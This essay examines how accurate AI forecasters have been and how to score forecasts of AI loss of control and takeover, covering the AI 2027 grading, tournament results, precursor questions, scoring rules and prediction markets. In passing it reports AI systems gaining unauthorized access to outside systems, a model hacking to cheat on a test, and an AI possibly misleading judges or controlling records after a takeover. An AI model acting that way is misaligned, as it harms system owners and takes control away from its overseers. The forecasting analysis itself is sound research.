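The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck, because two opposite errors nearly cancelled. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

How accurate company leaders have been directly affects the case for a takeover within a year or two. Under OpenAI's 18-month prediction, AI research would be automated by about March 2028. If the company's predictions take up to three times as long as stated to come true, as in Todd's rule of thumb, full automation could come as late as 2031. If they come true up to a year late, however far ahead they were made, it should come by early 2029. Either way, the prediction gives little support for full automation by May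 2027, which Christiano's one-year forecast seems to depend on.

### The grading of AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario contains enough dated predictions for a more detailed check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, changes that the scenario fits into 12 months would take about 18. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, it predicted AI agents that could order a meal but that few people would use, which was about right.

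Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own predictions. They published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gave a less flattering figure than the mean (75%) or median (84%) across individual predictions.

They later raised the estimate to about 75% using data to July 2026, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of that rise may come from grading a different set of predictions. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a clear miss. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software faults, but the best model scored 74.5%. The update does include other misses, such as the prediction that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which apparently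 hasn't happened.

The choice of grade greatly affects forecasts for 2027. Kokotajlo calculated in August that AI able to replace a leading company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, but in early 2028 at 60%.

The scenario has been fairly accurate for one that many readers thought extreme, though somewhat too fast overall. It underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The group's more recent error was also on the slow side, since its August forecasts implied that the speed-up Lifland and colleagues inferred in November was very unlikely. Moving every date later therefore wouldn't correct the group's forecasts.

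### Accuracy and risk estimates in the 2022 tournament

If people who forecast accurately over a few years also judge distant risks well, their estimates of existential risk deserve extra weight. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) listed as an open research question whether people who are well calibrated on short-term forecasts are also well calibrated on long-term ones. Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, but researchers can use the XPT to see whether participants who were more accurate on short-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of risk.

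By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Superforecasters predicted four AI results less accurately than experts did. Three were on language-model benchmarks, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

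On climate technology, however, experts were further off than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. These were not the AI experts, but they too had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore come from a general tendency to expect new technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

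The lack of a correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their risk estimates is only weak evidence that skill and risk estimates are unrelated, because luck plays a large part in scores on 38 questions, most of them not about AI. Individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a group of 169. Accurate forecasters may judge the risk better, but the XPT doesn't show what their judgment is.

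On catastrophes, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favors superforecasters' estimates over those of domain experts for separate reasons, partly because people who gave lower risks had been better at predicting other participants' answers, and partly because people who gave high risks seemed prone to pessimism. The paper acknowledges that there is little evidence from track records. But experts could well be right that AI will advance quickly and still exaggerate the chance of disaster, and their better scores on benchmark forecasts would not show this.

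Comparing whole groups also hides large differences within them. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the median forecast of LEAP's superforecasters was low, but a quarter of them expected AI to score at least 60% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030. The institute plans to identify the panel members who were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. This comparison would be a better test than the XPT, whose next large batch of answers comes in 2030, after the 2027 and 2028 forecasts have passed their deadlines.

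### A precursor question

Forecasts of small failures of control should be more relevant than forecasts of benchmark scores. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asked when an AI would get into systems outside its designated environment. In mid-2025, only 14 people had made a forecast. Their median date was 10 July 2028, with a 25% chance that it would happen before 30 January 2027 and a 25% chance that it would happen after 15 May 2030. The median of such a small group moves easily. It was also 6 June 2029 at around the same time, and it was 20 November 2028 in November 2025, when there were 16 forecasters and the question was still open.

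The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 appears to match the question's title, and so might the January Claude incident that Anthropic found only in August. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes several such incidents. The forecast appears to have missed, but a match with the title is not a formal resolution, and the correct date could depend on whether the criteria count when an incident happened or when it was reported.

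If the July incident counts, it came two years before the mid-2025 median. The 14 forecasters had given somewhat less than a 25% chance to a date that early. Events should fall in the earliest quarter of a well-calibrated group's range one time in four, so this one result is weak evidence that the forecasters were poor judges.

Similar questions don't show a consistent error either. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) opened on 9 December 2024 and covered events before 2025. Its 29 forecasters gave a probability of 5%, and the answer was no. This was a very weak test because only three weeks were left. But 5% in three weeks would be more than 50% a year at a constant rate, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 2028. Some forecasters may have chosen 5% simply as a convenient small number.

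In Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), 43 forecasters predicted the date of the first report that people had used an AI agent to do significant real-world harm. Their median prediction was May 2024, but the question was still unresolved in mid-2025. They apparently expected harm too early, unlike the group of 14, who expected a break-in later than it happened.

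### How many independent tests there have been

A single mistake can make forecasts on ten benchmarks too low. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so several of his forecasts were too low for the same reason. Epoch AI suggests that scores on different benchmarks may rise together because they all measure one underlying capability.

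The XPT's four AI results support the experts' view of AI progress much more strongly if they are independent. Experts had given each outcome about two to four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. If the results were independent, these likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 in favour of the experts' view. If all four had the same cause, they would amount to roughly one test, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, the fourth root of 65. A reader who first thought the two views equally likely should then give the experts' view a probability of about 74%, instead of more than 98%.

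Shared causes also make it harder to tell skill from luck. Someone who always expects rapid progress will be right about most benchmarks when progress is fast and wrong about most when it is slow. Progress was fast in 2024, so many such people now have impressive records. Forecasters who also predicted what would not change, such as those who expected little effect on employment, would offer better evidence of skill.

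### Timing and control

Forecasters' past accuracy about AI capabilities is most useful for judging when AI capable of taking control will arrive, but it is limited evidence even for that. Among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, those who expected AI to be better than humans at every task by 2030 predicted scores on research benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same scores but disagree about how much can be inferred from them. Erdil, for example, has argued for much later dates than Lifland mainly because he considers benchmarks a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing people.

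The record is much less informative about whether people would keep control. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that hacking benchmarks and expert tests had already given good reason to think the models were capable of such an attack. Those benchmarks did not measure whether the models would choose to carry one out. Forecasting a loss of control requires judging what far more capable AI would choose to do and whether people could stop it. Nobody has a scored record on either question.

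Forecasters who have predicted AI progress well should therefore get extra weight on arrival dates, but very little on the chance that control fails. Two invented forecasters gave 0.45% and 42% for a loss of control by the end of 2028. If a reader weights them equally and averages their arrival dates and their chances of failure separately, the combined forecast is about 13%. If the forecaster who gave 42% has predicted AI progress well, and the reader therefore gives that forecaster three quarters of the weight on arrival dates, the combined forecast rises to about 18%. Giving the same forecaster three quarters of the weight on the chance of failure too would raise it to about 25%, although none of the successful predictions was about control.

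## How to score and update a forecast before its event can settle it

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of losing control of AI by the end of 2027, and another gives 0.1%. If people still have control on 1 January 2028, the second forecaster will score only slightly better, which is weak evidence about whom to trust. If people have lost control, there may be nobody able or willing to score the forecasts. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to reward good forecasts of such events.

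### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast, *p*, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

On both, lower is better and a perfect forecast scores 0.

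| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Score | If control holds | If people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Brier | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | Brier | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 10% | Logarithmic | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 0.1% | Logarithmic | 0.001 | 6.91 |

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true belief. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but they differ in how strongly they discourage a false report. Someone who believes the risk is 10% and reports 10% expects a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Reporting 0.1% instead would make the expected score only slightly worse, at 0.10. On the logarithmic score, the same false report would more than double the expected penalty, from 0.33 to 0.69.

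The logarithmic score is better than the Brier score for rare disasters because it separates small probabilities more clearly. Even if people lost control, the Brier scores of a 0.1% forecast and a 0.01% forecast would differ by less than 0.002. But anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, however good their other forecasts were.

### A year without a loss of control

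A reader who trusts the two forecasters equally can use Bayes' rule to update that trust. One gave a quiet 2027 a 90% chance and the other gave it 99.9%, so after a quiet year the reader's trust in the 10% forecast should be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) = 47%

Trust in the 10% forecast started at 50%, and a year in which people kept control of AI has barely changed it. If people had lost control, that trust would have risen to 99%.

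Two years without a loss of control are somewhat stronger evidence than one. If the same forecasters had given 30% and 0.5% for the end of 2028, and no loss of control had happened by then, trust in the more worried one would fall from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.995) = 41%. This figure already accounts for 2027, so a reader who had moved to 47% a year earlier would now move to 41%, not lower.

A year without loss of control doesn't refute a 10% forecast, but it would be strong evidence against a 99% forecast, lowering trust in it from 50% to 1%.

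A quiet year can leave the reader more worried about the next one. At the start of 2027, the average of the two forecasts for that year is about 5%. After a quiet 2027, the worried forecaster's figures imply a 22% risk during 2028, and the other's imply 0.4%. The reader now trusts the worried forecaster slightly less, so weights these figures by 47% and 53%, which gives about 11%. The average rises because the worried forecaster always thought 2028 would be more dangerous than 2027.

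### Repeated and postponed warnings

Failed warnings do add up. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% every January for the year ahead, another gives 0.1%, and control always holds. Trust in the first falls to 37% after five years and 26% after ten, but takes 29 years to drop below 5%. Someone who gave 50% every year would reach 3% after only five. (The years don't have to be independent for this calculation, because each new forecast already takes the earlier quiet years into account.)

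These failures count against the person or method that produced them. They are much weaker evidence against someone else who issues a first warning for different reasons.

A forecaster who gives 50% for 2027, then 50% for 2028, and keeps moving the date can avoid ever being marked wrong if the audience remembers only the latest forecast. Moving a date is reasonable when the evidence changes, but the old forecast still needs a score. On Manifold, a site where people trade play money on predictions, one market grades the AI 2027 scenario's predictions separately, including one about the leading company's revenue in 2026. The authors have since moved their dates, but that doesn't change the grades for the original predictions.

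Scorers also have to avoid counting one quiet period several times. Christiano's 4% from September and his rough 10% from November both cover most of 2027, so a quiet 2027 should not count as two separate failures. A fair method is to score the forecast that stood on each day, then average the daily scores, so that a forecaster who revises ten times in a month gets no more weight than one who never revises.

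### Outcomes nobody could score

A forecast of human extinction from AI can be scored only if people survive, and in that case 0% gets a perfect Brier score. A forecaster who cared only about reputation would therefore do best to say 0%, whatever they believed. The Brier score would no longer be proper, because forecasters could not expect their best score from reporting their true beliefs. A takeover that left people alive would cause a milder version of the problem, since the AI might control the records, or people might have more urgent concerns than scoring old forecasts.

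If AI passed a point of no return in autumn 2027 and nobody noticed, scorers would wrongly record in January that humans had kept control. This possibility makes a quiet year even weaker evidence against the worried forecaster. Suppose half of all such losses would still be hidden at the end of 2027. The forecaster's probability of an apparently quiet year then rises from 90% to 95%, and after such a year the reader's trust in the forecaster should fall only to 49%. Organisers can reduce the problem by judging the question some years after the deadline, but only if they are still able to judge it then.

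### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring replaces the unknown outcome with other people's forecasts. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that this encourages honest work. If you expect the other group to research the question carefully, your best guess at their answer is your own best guess at the truth.

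They tested this on 1,284 people, who forecast ten things that would be known by the end of June 2021, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They offered some participants prizes for accuracy, offered others prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and gave a control group prizes at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group with prizes for accuracy did slightly better than the group with prizes for matching the panel.

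The test is less relevant to AI than it looks. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the test's set-up was closer to a different method, in which people predict a stand-in for the truth. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes for their own accuracy, so matching them meant matching people who had an incentive to be accurate. No organiser could give a panel that incentive on a question about losing control. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of a dozen forecasters estimate how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, but nobody could observe the true effects, so this showed only that the method is practical.

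Karger and colleagues identify several ways the method can fail:

- People can save effort by all giving an obvious answer, such as 0, and each will match the others.
- Someone who thinks the other group is too optimistic earns more by copying its optimism.
- Friends in different groups can agree on their answers.
- Forecasters may ignore information that they think the other group lacks.

Large groups help with the last problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But a larger group doesn't help with confidential evidence, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report. A forecaster who had seen it would still earn more by ignoring it.

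The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, and the people who did best at it gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

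The best reciprocal scorers may have been less worried because people who understand both sides' arguments conclude that the risk is low. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own estimate is 30% will tend to guess too high when most others are far below that, even if 30% is right. Hadshar adds that superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom know one another. Some evidence links skill at reciprocal scoring to accuracy on short-term questions. In this tournament, however, that accuracy had no clear relation to people's estimates of risk, so it probably doesn't explain why the best reciprocal scorers were less worried.

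The tournament's organisers mostly had to rely on forecasters' honesty. Astral Codex Ten notes that most of the prize money was for things other than predicting extinction, such as persuasive arguments and forecasts of smaller disasters. Reciprocal scoring can show that a forecaster knows what careful people believe, but it cannot detect a mistake they all share.

### Precursor questions

A precursor question rewards people for predicting a smaller event that will settle sooner. It is useful only if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast of losing control. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of losing control at 10%, and would move to 24% if a certain precursor occurred and to 4% if it didn't. If the precursor has a 30% chance of occurring, the forecast will move by 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4 percentage points on average. A precursor that would raise the forecast to 60% but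 has only a 1% chance of occurring would move it by about one point on average.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used this idea to search for good questions about human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, turned the interviews into 75 questions, and had eight superforecasters estimate how much the answers would change their minds. Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

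The best questions were still not very informative. The highest-rated one, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response being ineffective, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible. The second, about AI taking away people's basic rights or access to services by 2030, scored 3.6%. The answer would be yes, for example, if AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. A freeze that began in mid-2027 could not count until mid-2028, too late to help with a forecast for 2027. The best of the popular questions scored only 0.28%.

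It can also be hard to tell whether a precursor has occurred. Another highly rated question is whether developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI system after it seeks power, for instance by hacking. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in in July came close to this. Somebody would have to decide whether a model that hacks to cheat on a test counts as seeking power, and whether stopping the tests counts as disabling the model.

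People who disagree about the risk often disagree about which precursors matter. In the 2023 collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the worried participants would learn most from results in alignment research, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and from AI visibly seeking power in harmful ways. Good news about alignment might therefore reassure the worried participants without changing the sceptics' minds. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that reciprocal scoring be applied to this problem too, by having forecasters predict how informative others will find a question.

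Even a perfect record on precursors doesn't show that a forecaster interprets them correctly. Two people could both predict the July break-in, and one could raise their estimate of losing control from 10% to 25% while the other left it at 0.1%. Both would get the same score for predicting the break-in. McCaslin and colleagues want to check, as questions settle from 2030, whether forecasters change their minds by as much as they said they would. This would test their consistency, but not whether the change was right.

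### Conditional forecasts

In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), forecasters take four of the most informative precursors and estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 with and without each. In May 2026, prices in a similar Manifold market implied a 13% chance of extinction if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubled every two years from 2023 to 2030, and a 5% chance if it didn't.

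Conditional forecasts reward people for knowing how events are connected and make disagreements easier to find. But organisers can score only the forecast whose condition comes true, and only after the main event settles. The Metaculus series is due to end on 1 July 2100.

A more serious danger is reading these forecasts as advice. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one.

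A slowdown of AI development could produce the same illusion. In an invented example, there is a 30% chance that AI is very dangerous. Governments are then 60% likely to slow it down, compared with 10% if it is fairly safe. The risk of losing control of dangerous AI is 20% without a slowdown and 10% with one. For fairly safe AI, the figures are 1% and 0.5%. A slowdown therefore halves the risk in either case. Yet the correct conditional forecasts are

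P(loss of control given a slowdown) = (0.18 × 10% + 0.07 × 0.5%) / 0.25 = 7.3%

P(loss of control given no slowdown) = (0.12 × 20% + 0.63 × 1%) / 0.75 = 4.0%

Someone who read these figures as the effects of a slowdown would think it nearly doubled the risk. Karger and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately and nothing else changed. That question is about the policy's causal effect, but nobody can observe the outcome both with and without the policy, so organisers would have to use something like reciprocal scoring to reward good forecasts.

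### Panels that judge vague outcomes

Some questions are too vague for a fixed test, such as whether artificial general intelligence exists. The 2022 tournament instead asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it does. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The question will have a clear answer, but that answer might depend on whether Bostrom chooses to comment.

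A panel of judges makes the outcome depend less on one person. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* uses three judges whom the participants agreed on in advance. They will look at 20 leading AI papers from December 2026 and decide whether an AI agent did most of the work after getting a single high-level goal. The market's creator has a $1,000 bet on the answer with the founder of the company Archivara, so it was sensible to leave the decision to judges. On 24 March 2026, the market had 25 traders and a price of 11%.

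These methods reward people for predicting what the judges will decide, which can differ from the truth if the judges lack evidence. Published papers leave out the research that AI companies keep secret, and the same companies would probably hold much of the evidence about a loss of control. An AI system that had gained influence might also mislead the judges, or the judges might disagree with one another.

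A panel that can't reach a verdict could give a probability instead. Suppose that in 2030 the judges put the chance that humanity passed a point of no return in 2027 at 20%. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is then 0.17 for a forecaster who gave 10% and 0.20 for one who gave 0.1%. The first forecaster would win whenever the panel gave more than about 5%. A panel of worried experts would therefore probably favour the first forecaster and a panel of sceptics the second, so the original disagreement would become a disagreement about which judges to choose.

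### Why market prices are unreliable here

Prediction markets normally reward accuracy with winnings. A share might pay $1 if an event happens, so someone who believes the chance is 10% should be willing to pay up to 10 cents. But money might be worth little after an AI takeover. If *v* is the value of a dollar after a takeover compared with a dollar now, the highest price worth paying is

price = *p* × *v*

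If *v* is one tenth, a person who puts the risk at 10% should pay only 1 cent. If humanity goes extinct, *v* is zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, well known for arguing that AI will probably kill everyone, commented on a Manifold market about AI causing mass deaths before 2030. He observed that traders could win only if the catastrophe left the market able to pay. The price was 5% on 16 March 2025, with seven traders.

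Prices on losing control can also be too high. Suppose a share that pays $1 if control holds for three years costs 97 cents. Buying it earns about 1% a year, less than many safe investments, so someone who is sure control will hold has little reason to correct the price. Scrooge McDuck, a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, considers both problems and concludes that prices on extinction from AI behave like opinion polls. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls such markets "mana-weighted polls", after Manifold's play money. The creator of another Manifold market, on human extinction before 2030, thinks the incentives that usually make markets accurate become a disadvantage on such questions.

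The prices below are from three Manifold markets: *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* and one by the user James Dillard.

| Event | Price | Traders | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI incident causes $1 billion of damage or 100 deaths by the end of 2027 | 45% | 70 | 12 July 2025 |
| The same by the end of 2028 | 53% | 70 | 12 July 2025 |
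| Rogue AI causes a million deaths before 2030 | 3% | 8 | 7 February 2026 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | 14% | 814 | 12 June 2026 |

None of these events is a loss of control. The extinction market has by far the most traders, but those who bet on extinction can't collect, and those who bet against it may have to wait until 2100. The 3% comes from only eight people. Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, which is good enough for elections but not for telling 3% from 0.1%. The markets on billion-dollar incidents are more trustworthy than the extinction market in that traders would still be able to collect and spend their winnings. Scrooge McDuck therefore proposes a series of markets on increasing numbers of deaths, to show how quickly the probability falls as the number rises. However, a takeover might not resemble a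 larger ordinary accident, so extrapolating from these markets to a takeover would be a guess.

### Bets with payment in advance

A bet on the end of the world can avoid worthless winnings if the optimist pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet with the same deadline, against Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended.

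For the pessimist, this is a loan that they have to repay only if the world survives. If the pessimist could otherwise borrow at an interest rate of *r* above inflation for *t* years, the fair repayment for each dollar is

(1 + *r*)^*t* / (1 − *p*)

Assuming 5% interest and about three and a half years remaining when Colbourn accepted, doubling the money is fair if the chance of the world ending is about 41%. Colbourn should accept only if he puts the risk above that, or gains something else from the bet, such as attention for his warning. Caplan should accept if he puts it lower. Forecasters who put the risk at 10% and at 0.1% would both take Caplan's side, so the bet can't show which of them is more accurate. Over the 13 years of Yudkowsky's bet, the fair probability is only about 6%, because an ordinary loan would nearly double in that time.

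A one-year bet that separated a 10% risk from a 0.1% risk would involve small differences in repayment. At 5% interest, the fair repayment on $100 is about $117 if the risk is 10% and $105 if it is 0.1%. A 10% chance that the borrower fails to pay raises the fair repayment as much as a 10% chance that the world ends, so the lender's terms would reflect trust in the borrower as much as beliefs about AI. Requiring the borrower to set the money aside would remove the doubt about repayment, but also most of the benefit of getting the money early.

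Caplan argues that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. That follows only for people who think the end is both near and very likely. Those who put the risk at 10% would, by their own estimate, have a 90% chance of having to repay the debt.

Both of Caplan's bets are about whether the world ends, not whether humans lose control of AI. Under the 2017 terms, which the bet with Colbourn repeats, the world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth. If AI took over in 2028 and left people alive, Caplan would win both bets.
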